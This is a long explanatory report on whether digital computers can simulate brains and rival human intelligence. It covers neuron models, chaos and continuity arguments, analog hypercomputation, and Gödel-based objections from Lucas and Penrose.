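# Can computers simulate the brain and rival human intelligence soon? The arguments and the evidence

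## What is being claimed, and what is being denied?

Brain simulation uses computers to reproduce the activity of a nervous system. That nervous system may be as small as a millimetre-long worm's, with about 300 nerve cells (neurons), or as large as a human's, with about 86 billion. Neuroscientists have built such simulations for decades, mostly of small pieces of tissue and mostly to test ideas about how the tissue works. Some also want to build a working software copy of an animal's whole brain, and one day of a person's. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a separate field, whose engineers want to build machines that do what intelligent beings do. Their programs so far borrow very little from brain anatomy.

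A number of neuroscientists, philosophers and mathematicians object to the claims that people make for both. Digital computers, they argue, cannot do what even an insect's brain does, so predictions of imminent machine intelligence must be wrong. That "so" runs together three questions:

1. Can a digital computer simulate a brain at all, however long it takes?
2. Could anyone do it within the next decade or two?
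3. Could machines rival human intelligence in that time by any route, whether or not they copy a brain?

Answering one of these questions settles less about the others than people tend to assume. Machines of some other design might become as capable as people even if no computer could ever simulate a brain, and simulation may be possible in principle but still a very long way off. The one firm link to the question about rivalry is that anyone who got a human brain running in software at a useful speed within twenty years would thereby have built a machine that rivals human intelligence.

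The mathematician and science writer Jonathan Tennenbaum holds one of these mixed positions. In *AI must learn you can't digitalize life* (2020), he calls it nonsense to understand neurons by analogy with digital computers. Yet he expects engineers someday to build a new type of AI with proteins as analog parts, whose state varies continuously instead of jumping between fixed values. He gives no date and doesn't claim that the result would match a person, but he plainly thinks better machines are possible even if the brain can't be copied digitally.

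Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists and found a different mixture. The median respondent gave even odds that someone will have copied a worm's brain in software by about 2045, a mouse's by 2065 and a human's by 2125. Only 10.3 per cent put the chance of ever copying a human brain below one in ten. For the typical respondent, then, the thing is possible, but not for a century. (Few of the people invited replied: 12.1 per cent of the memory specialists and 7.3 per cent of a larger group of computational and systems neuroscientists. The medians may not hold for the whole profession.)

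Maximilian Schons, a physician who led a 2025 review of brain modelling, distinguishes copying brains from building intelligent machines. Schons (2025) writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that large language models, the text-predicting programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, "may reach human‑scale intelligence by imitating us", but that this wouldn't make them copies of anyone's brain. In another essay, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he expects the first human brain on a computer within a few decades, not a few years. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle whose scientist Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the review, similarly described it in May 2026 as a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away.

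Others move between the question of whether the brain can be simulated and the question of when. In 2006 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had just started the Blue Brain Project to simulate a piece of rat cortex, wrote that there was "no fundamental obstacle" to modelling the brain and that detailed models of mammalian brains, including the human one, were therefore likely in the near future. He goes from possibility to timing with little support except the growth of computing speed. Tennenbaum, who quotes the passage in an earlier article of his series, goes from timing to possibility. He objects to the hype about simulating a human brain in the foreseeable future, and in the same article he attributes to living things an "irreducible complexity" that would seem to rule the project out for good. Some disputes are about timing from the start. In Scientific American's *Artificial brains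 are imminent, not*, a columnist replies to the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and objects to the word "soon".

### Why the argument turns to animals

Sceptics often cite ants or worms rather than humans. The blog post *Artificial intelligence false claims* (2011) predicts that it will be very difficult to match even "the free-living intelligence of an ant" by digital means. A contributor to Skeptic magazine asks whether anyone has modelled the brain of any animal, however simple, and immediately turns to the worm. Mind Matters, a website that campaigns against strong claims for AI, ranks fruit flies, bees and squirrels above current machines, arguing that real intelligence belongs to a living body dealing with its surroundings.

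Small animals are a good choice because they perceive, move and learn without language, in a world that nobody has simplified for them. A machine trained on a large amount of human writing may therefore seem clever for reasons unrelated to what a bee can do. Small animals also make the claim about simulation easier to check, because researchers can examine the whole nervous system under a microscope.

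The animal examples support two different arguments, though, and evidence for one need not help the other. Sceptics complain that nobody has a convincing digital worm, which is a point about simulating brains. They also complain that no robot can forage like an ant, but that is about what machines can do, and a robot that foraged as well as an ant would answer it even if its internal workings were nothing like an ant's.

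The five animals that dominate the research have nervous systems of enormously different sizes. The counts below for the fly, the mouse and the human come from the Allen Institute, and the count for the zebrafish larva comes from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Some of what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300, in the whole body | crawls, searches for food, follows chemical and temperature gradients, learns which smells go with food or harm |
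| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | hunts prey, escapes, responds to light, learns |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000, in the brain | walks, flies, grooms, fights, courts with song, learns |
| Mouse | about 70 million | shows a far wider repertoire, with marked differences between individuals |
| Human | about 86 billion | adds language and what people build on it |

The worm behaves more flexibly than one might expect of an animal with 300 neurons. When its food disappears, it first searches nearby with sharp turns and then ranges more widely (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Males will leave food to look for a mate, and the worms have states that resemble sleep.

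### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives signals mostly on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. In most neurons the outgoing signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that occurs at full size or not at all. In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, compared the spike to a binary digit. He also called living organisms part digital and part analog, and said he would disregard the analog part to keep the discussion simple.

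Spikes reach other neurons through synapses. At a typical synapse, the arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. A neuron commonly has thousands of these inputs. The strength of a synapse can change with experience, and most neuroscientists think much of learning consists of such changes. A connectome is a map of all the connections in a nervous system, down to single synapses.

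Two complications matter for the rest of this report. First, some neurons don't spike. In the worm, only a few seem to, and many cells pass on smoothly varying voltages instead. Second, neuromodulators such as dopamine, or small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, change how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same wiring can behave differently from one hour to the next. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, roughly one per neuron, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues their effects last from seconds to hours. The neurobiologist Eve Marder has spent about forty years studying a cluster of 30 neurons in the lobster, on which dozens of these substances act.

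### Simulation and emulation

People ordinarily call any computer model of a brain a simulation. Specialists often use the word more narrowly, in a sense that Zanichelli and colleagues take from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In this sense, a *simulation* produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it need not reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An *emulation* produces the same outputs by reproducing those causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

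Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions well enough to produce convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would contain any physical trace of the memory, so it could report the memory or report that there was none.

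On these definitions, a large language model counts as a brain simulation, and Schons calls such models "widely successful" ones. Other people use the word for something narrower, such as a laborious model of rat cortex. "Computers can already simulate people" and "nobody has simulated a worm" can therefore both be true, because they use "simulate" in different senses.

A current project shows how easily the labels mislead. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that over five years researchers will record about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people and train an AI model on them. Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute says the purpose is to predict brain dynamics. The scans come from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood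 flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Neither shows individual neurons at work across the brain. So the model could become very good at predicting scans and would still be a simulation at the level of neurons.

An emulation can have the right kinds of parts and still predict badly, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity to measure against the living animal. Researchers use the phrase "whole brain" loosely, but Zanichelli and colleagues require the model to include at least 90 per cent of the neurons.

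### How much detail?

Because emulation is defined "at some chosen level", people can disagree about which level is enough. A model that reproduces every spike and synapse is an emulation at that level, but a critic who thinks that learning depends on chemistry inside the cell will say that it leaves out the causes that matter.

The coarsest models in use have units that output a single number, a sort of average firing rate, and no spikes. Artificial neural networks, the basis of current AI, have units of this kind. Next comes the point neuron, which ignores the cell's shape. Its standard version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, tracks one voltage V for the whole cell:

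τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here I is the incoming current, R is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ is a constant that sets how quickly charge leaks away. Input pushes V up or down while the leak pulls it back towards its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets V.

Real dendrites do more than collect current. Michael Häusser of University College London and a co-author have argued that dendritic branches transform their inputs locally, which makes one neuron resemble a small two-layer network. Multi-compartment models allow for this by dividing the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage. Modellers can add Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the opening and closing of ion channels, the protein pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. More detailed models could include the receptors at each synapse,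 the diffusion of neuropeptides, the shapes of single proteins and, in the limit, the motion of every molecule. Each added level of detail requires more computing power and more measurement.

Models also differ in how many types of cell they include, whether their synapses change, whether they have neuromodulators, and how finely they divide time. A model may be detailed in one respect and crude in the rest. Schons sets a high standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, which must have a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, multi-compartment cells, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body.

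Nobody knows how detailed a model of the brain has to be. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a strictly empirical question. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran a survey that asked specifically about long-term memory. Most respondents thought a model could ignore the atomic details of molecules, and most thought it could not ignore structures within cells about 500 nanometres across. They disagreed about the scales in between.

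### Computers, Turing machines and the word "computable"

A digital computer stores data as symbols from a finite set, in practice ones and zeros, and changes them step by step according to a program. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised version, based on the work of human clerks who were then called "computers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it as having a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares, each with room for one symbol. At each step the machine reads one square. A fixed rule for its current state and that symbol then determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

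A Turing machine is extremely slow, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no computer that anyone could ever build can calculate anything that a Turing machine cannot.

A number is *computable* if a Turing machine can print as many of its digits as anyone wants, one after another. Whole numbers, fractions, π and e are computable, but most numbers on the continuous number line are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that this is because all possible programs can be put in a numbered list, whereas Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list could hold all the points on a line. A function, meaning a rule that assigns an output to each input, is computable if some Turing machine works out the right output every time. Neither definition limits time or memory, so a calculation that takes billions of years still counts. A proof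 that the brain is computable would therefore not establish when a computer could first simulate it.

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could follow by rote with pencil and paper. People often stretch this into the claim that a Turing machine can simulate a brain, or any physical system. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) quotes the encyclopedia's flat rejection of that inference. The thesis covers only rote procedures, and whether a brain's activity amounts to one is a separate question.

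The encyclopedia article *Computation and the Brain* makes the optimistic case more carefully, saying that if some mathematical function describes how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, then in a very abstract sense a Turing machine can mimic it. But some well-defined functions are not computable, so the brain's function would have to be computable, or close enough to a computable one for the difference not to matter. The Church-Turing thesis, which concerns what a clerk can calculate on paper, does not establish this. In *Computationalism, Church-Turing Thesis, Church-Turing Fallacy*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini treats the view that computation explains our mental capacities as an empirical hypothesis that the thesis does not support.

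## Can a computer that works in steps reproduce a brain that works continuously?

The Church-Turing thesis leaves open whether a computer could do whatever a brain does. One obvious reason for doubt is that a computer goes from one definite state to the next, and nothing in between affects the result, whereas voltages, chemical concentrations and electric fields in a brain change smoothly. Several critics conclude that no machine working in steps can properly reproduce a brain, though they agree less on why.

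### The arguments for impossibility

Tennenbaum gives the simplest version in the seventh of his eight articles for Asia Times:

1. A digital computer can copy another digital computer perfectly, because both work in steps. To simulate a continuous process, it must first chop time into intervals and space into a grid.
2. The result is only an approximation. Shorter intervals and a finer grid improve it, but they multiply the calculations, often beyond what a supercomputer can manage.
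3. The computer misses whatever happens between the grid points, and in some systems a tiny event can later change everything. In weather forecasting this is the butterfly effect.
4. The brain is such a system. A waiting hunter hears the slightest noise, and whole regions of the brain respond.
5. So the model and the brain must part company, and quickly.

He separately argues that quantum events are unpredictable in principle. He concludes that emulation could work only if one could leave out "99.99% of the physics" and still get the right answers.

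The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, known for connecting brains to machines, and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel go further in their book *The Relativistic Brain* (2015). Tennenbaum objects that the computer's answer is approximate. Nicolelis and Cicurel think that for part of the brain's activity no program could work out the answer at all. Pacífico and Dantas (2023) reviewed the book for a Brazilian medical journal, and a blog post, Social Democracy for the 21st Century's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), summarises it at more length. Put together, the argument is roughly this:

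1. Neurons signal by spikes, which are more or less digital. But the activity of neurons and of large bundles of nerve fibres also creates electromagnetic fields, which vary continuously and act back on the neurons.
2. The mind arises from these fields.
3. Nobody can separate the information in such a system from the tissue that carries it, as one can copy a program off a computer.
4. No program can compute how the fields arise or what they do.
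5. So no Turing machine can simulate a brain. If the brain is a computer of any sort, it is a "hypercomputer", which can do things that no Turing machine can.

The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, which has little support. In an interview with Kathleen Miles, an editor at Noema Magazine, Nicolelis describes non-computable functions as "things that cannot be solved analytically". But lacking an analytic solution is different from being non-computable. An equation has an analytic solution if a formula gives the answer directly. The motion of three or more bodies under gravity has no general formula, but computers calculate it step by step to whatever accuracy the job requires. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, gives the example of NASA landing a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and bringing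 samples home. Engineers also routinely compute electromagnetic fields for antennas and motors.

Some mathematics supports the view that a computer working in steps can't reproduce every continuous process. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that a wave equation can have a non-computable solution even when its starting conditions are computable. But they constructed those starting conditions for the purpose, and nobody has found anything like them in a brain.

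Nicolelis and Cicurel offer 23 predictions that others could use to refute their theory, according to Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*. One prediction the blog post reports is that the nerve bundles stop working as "biological coils" under anaesthesia. Another is that more complex brains needed more white matter (the tissue that these bundles form). Both predictions could be true even if the fields are computable.

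Nicolelis also argues from evolution. He told Miles that nobody can reverse engineer the brain because nobody drew up a blueprint for it. *Brains beyond computers* (2026), the abstract of a talk, makes the related objection that brains are not machines, because a machine is something that someone made for a purpose. This may be a good reason to avoid the word "machine", but it is a weak reason to think simulation is impossible, since meteorologists routinely simulate hurricanes, which nobody designed either.

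The most elaborate case comes from the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs it with page references. Shortened, it goes:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematics can model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
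3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" for systems with seven properties, which Simon goes through. The parts and boundaries of a complex system change over time. Different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several of the basic forces of physics act at once. The system is non-ergodic, which means that averaging over its past doesn't tell you where it will go next. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and the way it interacts with its surroundings keeps changing. It is also chaotic, so small differences at the start lead to large ones later. Landgrebe and Smith think that a brain has all seven properties. Officially, they require a model of such a system only to be "adequate", which means that its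 errors make no difference to the purpose for which someone built it.

### One neuron, calculated in steps

Arithmetic can settle part of this. Take the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simple model that sums its input, leaks charge and spikes at a threshold. Give it a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds (ms), a steady drive R·I of 20 millivolts (mV) and a threshold of 15 mV, and let it reset to zero, which is also its resting value. Calculus then gives its voltage at every instant after a reset:

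V(t) = 20 (1 − e^(−t/20))

The neuron spikes when V reaches 15. At that moment e^(−t/20) equals one quarter, so the exact interval between spikes is 20 ln 4 ms, or about 27.73 ms.

A computer without this formula can use Euler's method, the crudest way of working in steps. It takes the voltage's present rate of change, assumes that this rate holds for a whole step of length h, and moves the voltage accordingly:

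V_new = V + (h/20)(20 − V)

With steps of 1 ms, V goes 0, 1, 1.95, 2.85 and so on. After 27 steps it is 14.993 mV, just below the threshold, so the model neuron spikes at step 28.

| Length of step | Interval between spikes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 28 ms | 0.27 ms |
| 0.1 ms | 27.7 ms | 0.026 ms |
| 0.01 ms | 27.72 ms | 0.006 ms |
| Exact solution | 27.73 ms | none |

Tennenbaum is right on both counts: the computer never gets exactly the right answer, and each row of the table takes ten times as much work as the one above it. But whether an error of 0.27 ms matters depends on how precise a real neuron's timing is.

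In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) measured this in slices of rat cortex by giving a neuron the same stimulus repeatedly and comparing the spikes. A constant stimulus produced imprecisely timed spikes, but a fluctuating one, made to resemble the input a neuron gets from its synapses, produced spikes whose timing repeated to within less than 1 ms. The 1 ms steps therefore look a little coarse, since the real variation may be well below a millisecond. With 0.1 ms steps, the error is about a fortieth of a millisecond.

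In a living brain, spike timing can vary by more than the errors in these calculations. *Synaptic Basis for the Generation of Response Variation in Auditory Cortex* reports recordings from a neuron during ten repeats of the same tone. The neuron spiked at 14.82 ms on average, with a spread of 1.93 ms, which is seven times the error of the coarse calculation and more than seventy times that of the finer one. Its inputs arrived with a spread of only 0.32 ms, so most of the variation arose in the cell itself as it summed them.

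Real neurons are least precise under a steady drive like the one in the worked example. This is probably because ion channels open and close partly at random, as *Accurate and Fast Simulation of Channel Noise in Conductance-Based Model Neurons* explains, and a strongly fluctuating input reduces the effect of this noise. *Reproducibility and variability in neural spike trains* (1997) describes the same contrast in a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly's visual system, which fires irregularly when the scene moves at constant speed and much more reproducibly when the motion varies naturally.

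### Do the errors grow?

Matching a single interval is an easy test, because errors can add up over many. With 1 ms steps, the model neuron falls a further 0.27 ms behind at every spike, and after about a hundred spikes it is a whole interval late. With 0.1 ms steps, which make each interval slightly too short, it would be 2.6 ms early by then. A real neuron under a steady current also drifts, and at random. Brian 2's *Example*, a demonstration that comes with that neural simulator, gives 25 identical model neurons the same constant current plus a little noise, and they don't stay in step with one another. To stay in step with a real neuron for minutes, a simulation would have to match it more closely than the neuron would match itself on a second trial.

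When the input fluctuates, small errors actually shrink. Suppose two copies of the model neuron differ in voltage by δ and receive the same input. The input cancels out of the difference, which leaves

τ dδ/dt = −δ, so δ(t) = δ(0) e^(−t/τ)

After 20 ms the voltage difference between the two copies has fallen to 37 per cent of its starting value, and after 100 ms to less than 1 per cent. The next sharp rise in the input then pushes both copies over the threshold at nearly the same moment. The leak removes a calculation error in the same way.

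A microvolt can matter, though, when the input only just reaches the threshold, because one copy may spike while the other doesn't. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* reports this effect in real cortical neurons. As the experimenters increased the size of a fluctuating current, the spike times stayed stable over wide ranges, but at particular values a small change shifted them a lot. In a network, one extra spike can reach thousands of other neurons and alter the timing of some of their spikes. So Tennenbaum is probably right that the brain has butterfly effects, but it's less clear how common they are. Simon cites models and brain imaging which suggest that activity in the cortex is chaotic, or weakly so, in some cases, but he thinks it may instead stay near the edge of chaos without crossing it.

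If the cortex is chaotic, an error in simulating it grows roughly as δ(t) = δ(0) e^(λt), where λ measures how strong the chaos is. Landgrebe and Smith have this in mind when they write that the results of even an approximate model "will deviate exponentially from reality". To keep the error below some limit ε until time T, the calculation has to start with an error no larger than ε e^(−λT), which takes λT/ln 10 extra decimal places. Predicting twice as far ahead therefore takes twice as many extra places. That can require a great deal of computation, especially with a method as crude as Euler's, but chaos by itself doesn't make anything non-computable. Forecasts of a real brain fail because nobody can measure its state to fifty decimal places, and random molecular events would immediately disturb the fiftieth place anyway.

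### Analog machines that outdo Turing machines

Those random events also count against the idea that the brain is a hypercomputer. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, partly with Eduardo Sontag, proved a related mathematical result. She showed that an artificial neural network whose units feed back into one another can compute things that no Turing machine can, if its connection strengths can be arbitrary real numbers.

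In simplified form, the network's advantage comes from answers already stored in the digits of a connection strength. Suppose all possible programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the nth digit of a strength w after the decimal point is 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. Turing proved that no Turing machine can work out all of these digits. A network that contains w can read them off by multiplying w by ten, noting the digit in front of the decimal point, removing it and repeating. If the strengths are ordinary fractions, the network can do no more than a Turing machine.

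So the extra power comes entirely from a number of unlimited precision, which the network would have to receive and store without error. Noise of one part in a million would make every digit after about the sixth unreadable. More generally, Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that any analog noise, however small, reduces a model that covers networks of noisy spiking neurons to the power of a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no endless tape, so it is weaker than a Turing machine.

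The theorem's model moves through time in steps, which someone who thinks the brain works continuously might not accept. The automaton could also need an astronomical number of states, so the result doesn't show how hard a brain would be to simulate in practice. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that brains use unlimited precision. Neurons are unlikely to have such precision, since the timing of their spikes varies by a millisecond or so. Nobody has built a device with unlimited precision from other parts, either. *Turing is among us* notes that nobody has yet invented a mechanical process of computation that a Turing machine couldn't, in theory, approximate as closely as one likes.

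Landgrebe and Smith can accept all this, because their argument doesn't require the brain to be a better computer. As Simon notes, they deny that intelligence is computation of any kind, analog or digital.

### Weather and climate

If noise limits the precision that a brain can use, it also limits the precision that a simulation needs. If someone could restart a chaotic brain from yesterday's state, with only slight differences in the random motion of its molecules, it would soon behave differently than it did the first time. A simulation would therefore not be a worse copy just because its behavior also diverged.

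The sensible target is therefore typical behaviour. Climate models are as chaotic as any weather forecast, so scientists can't use them to predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon in 2060, but they can estimate how often it will rain there in spring. Similarly, *Brain Computation*, a book chapter, argues that we will probably never predict a single act such as Michelangelo's carving of the Pietà, but that we can predict with increasing accuracy the kinds of things people are likely to do.

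Simon uses this distinction against Landgrebe and Smith. He grants for the sake of argument that nobody could build a model guaranteed to make all the choices he would make, just as nobody can say which houses a particular hurricane will hit. But nobody could do this for an artificial neural network either without knowing its exact connection strengths. Making one connection slightly stronger may change a few decisions, with large consequences later. Since artificial neural networks are digital, this kind of unpredictability can't show that the brain isn't digital. Chaos also doesn't rule out a model that behaves as a representative human brain would.

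He compares it to the drum machines of the 1980s, which couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but still produced music.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that a computer doesn't become a complex system by producing output that resembles a complex system's. That is true, but it doesn't address the dispute, which was about whether a computer could reproduce what a brain does. Someone can believe that it could without claiming that the computer would be the same sort of thing as a brain.

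To copy a particular person, a simulation must get that person's "climate" right, with the same memories, skills and habits. These last for decades despite molecular noise, so whatever stores them can't depend on the fiftieth decimal place, which is encouraging. But a climate model with a mistake in its physics gets the climate wrong as well as the weather, and shorter time steps won't correct that.

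### "Cannot" and "cannot yet"

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university in Buffalo, accuses Landgrebe and Smith of using "cannot" in two senses, sometimes to mean that no currently known mathematics can model a complex system and sometimes that no mathematics ever could. They say they mean the second, and they compare their thesis to the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They support the thesis with a long survey of methods that fail and the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics won't come, but they offer no comparable proof.

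He also thinks they ask for too much. People aren't perfect drivers, and a self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. Every model leaves things out, and is often better for it. Trying to follow every atom of gas in a balloon, for example, would only distract the balloonist.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that their argument doesn't involve perfection, and that Rapaport introduced the idea. They claim that our mathematics can't model any complex system. They say we don't understand how a foraging parrot deals with a new situation, let alone how people talk, so we don't know how to emulate either "at any level of exactness". Rapaport had also asked what turbulence, one of their favourite examples, has to do with cognition. They reply that blood flow in the vessels that supply the neurons is turbulent, and that electric currents spread through the brain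 in a similar way.

Landgrebe and Smith have a point about perfection, given their definition of an adequate model, but it makes their case harder to prove. If a good-enough model will do, they have to show that no such model of a brain can exist, and the seven properties don't show this. The weather has most of those properties, yet forecasters can make useful predictions about a week ahead. Engineers can't calculate every eddy around an aircraft wing, but they model the flow well enough to design passenger aircraft. Landgrebe and Smith accept that an engineered system can approximate some complex processes, so only experiments can show whether the brain is one of them. A modeller would want to know whether individual eddies in the blood change what neurons do, or whether only the average supply of oxygen matters.

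Simon also quotes a shorter argument of theirs. Anything that runs on a computer is a process in a "logic system", their term for a system simple enough to predict, so they conclude that a computer can model only logic systems. Simon objects that this confuses what a model consists of with what it represents, since equations on paper can describe things that aren't made of paper.

### Which details matter?

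The continuity argument is much stronger as a warning about how much computing power a simulation needs. The neuron in the worked example has one variable, but a multi-compartment neuron with realistic ion channels may have thousands, some of which change so fast that the simulation needs shorter time steps. A model of chemicals diffusing through a cell also needs a grid in space. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid gives eight times as many points and usually requires shorter time steps too. Simulating most of the physics that Tennenbaum says is missing could soon require more computing power than anyone will ever have.

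More computing power fixes only errors of calculation, not a model that leaves out a process the brain depends on. Tennenbaum notes that electrical pulses travel and heat escapes in a chip between ticks of the clock, yet another computer can reproduce the chip's results with complete accuracy. It can leave out nearly all of the physics because engineers designed the circuits so that small changes in voltage don't turn a 0 into a 1. Neurons weren't designed for this, although their leak of charge and all-or-nothing spike give some of the same protection. It is much less clear whether the slower chemistry inside the cell has anything similar, or whether small variations there add up to change how the brain behaves.

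The brain's noise may also be useful. Synapses often fail to pass on a spike, and Maass and Natschläger, in *A Model for Fast Analog Computation Based on Unreliable Synapses*, used theory and simulations to argue that this unreliability could have a function in networks where pools of neurons carry a signal together. A modeller who replaced each synapse with its average behaviour might lose something that matters. An essay in Scientific American goes further and argues that if we can never know the right kind of variability to include, a simulated brain is just a digital system that does what its makers want. That goes too far, because the makers can't choose how the animal behaves. They can add one source of variability at a time, run the model again, and check whether it gets closer to recordings from the living brain.

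## Do Gödel's theorem or quantum physics put the mind beyond computers?

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose believe they have a proof that mathematics could never model a brain, at least for the part of the mind that does mathematics. Both start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Lucas concludes that minds are not machines. Penrose, who takes the brain to be a physical object like any other, concludes that it uses some physics that no computer can simulate, and he has proposed a place inside the neuron where this might happen.

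### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, stated so exactly that a computer could check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic (the whole numbers with addition and multiplication), there is a true sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that F cannot prove.

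To construct G(F), Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Under this coding, G(F) means "F does not prove G(F)". If F proved G(F), it would also prove the negation of G(F), which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

Gödel's second theorem follows from the first. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)", because the reasoning in the last paragraph can be coded as ordinary arithmetic. If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G(F), which it can't. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

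Penrose prefers a version about computer programs, which is equivalent because every program that prints theorems corresponds to a formal system and vice versa. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, traces its proof to Turing. The proof starts with a numbered list of all the programs that take one whole number as input, where C_q(n) is the qth program running on the number n. It then assumes that a program A detects computations that run for ever. Given q and n, A stops only if C_q(n) never stops, but A may also fail to stop for some computations that run for ever.

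1. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on only one number, so this program is somewhere on the list. Call its place k, so that A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n).
2. Let n be k itself. Then A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
3. If A(k, k) stopped, that would mean that C_k(k) never stops. But they are the same computation, so A(k, k) can't stop.
4. Therefore C_k(k) never stops. Anyone who follows the argument knows this, and A cannot detect it.

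Strictly, though, you know it only if you know that A makes no mistakes. Most of the dispute about minds and machines is about that condition.

### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) applies the theorem to the mind. He reasons that any machine has a fixed number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so someone with enough paper could write out all its work as proofs in a formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, that system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true. But a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. Since this holds for every machine, Lucas concludes that no machine is a complete model of a mind.

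An obvious reply is to build a second machine that includes the missing sentence. Lucas answers that the second machine has its own Gödel sentence. Adding a rule that supplies Gödel sentences endlessly doesn't help, because the enlarged system still has one it can't prove. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent proposes a machine and he points to its flaw.

Lucas expects machines to outdo people in many ways. He thinks engineers may one day reproduce any particular piece of human behaviour, though never all of it in one machine, so the new theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 don't contradict him. He also allows that a very complicated artefact might start getting the Gödel question right. He would then say that its builders had created a mind, and he would no longer call it a machine. So even if his argument worked, it wouldn't rule out people building something that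 rivals human intelligence.

### How would anyone know that the machine is consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the weak point in 1960, when he criticised an earlier version of the argument. I can prove that a machine's Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent, but the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, I have to know that the machine is consistent, and if it is complicated enough I probably don't.

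A machine equivalent to a mathematician would be very complicated. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a program simulating a whole brain would run on a given statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". It wouldn't look like a list of axioms and rules. Mathematicians can convert any such program into one, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the program, so nobody could tell by inspecting them that they never lead to a contradiction.

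In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, Benacerraf (2003, first published in 1967) accuses Lucas of equivocating about what counts as proof. Gödel's theorem stops the machine from proving its Gödel sentence from its own axioms by its own rules. Lucas can't prove the sentence from those axioms and rules either; he argues for it informally, from outside the system. So we may be machines but unable to find out which ones.

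Lucas (1968) replies in *Satan stultified* that he has a recipe for refuting any particular machine that someone proposes, and never meant to give a single formal proof. He adds that a mechanist who can't say which machine we are has a theory with no content. That last claim goes too far, because the view that the brain is computable implies, for example, that a detailed enough simulation would behave as a brain does, and we can test this without first identifying anyone's program.

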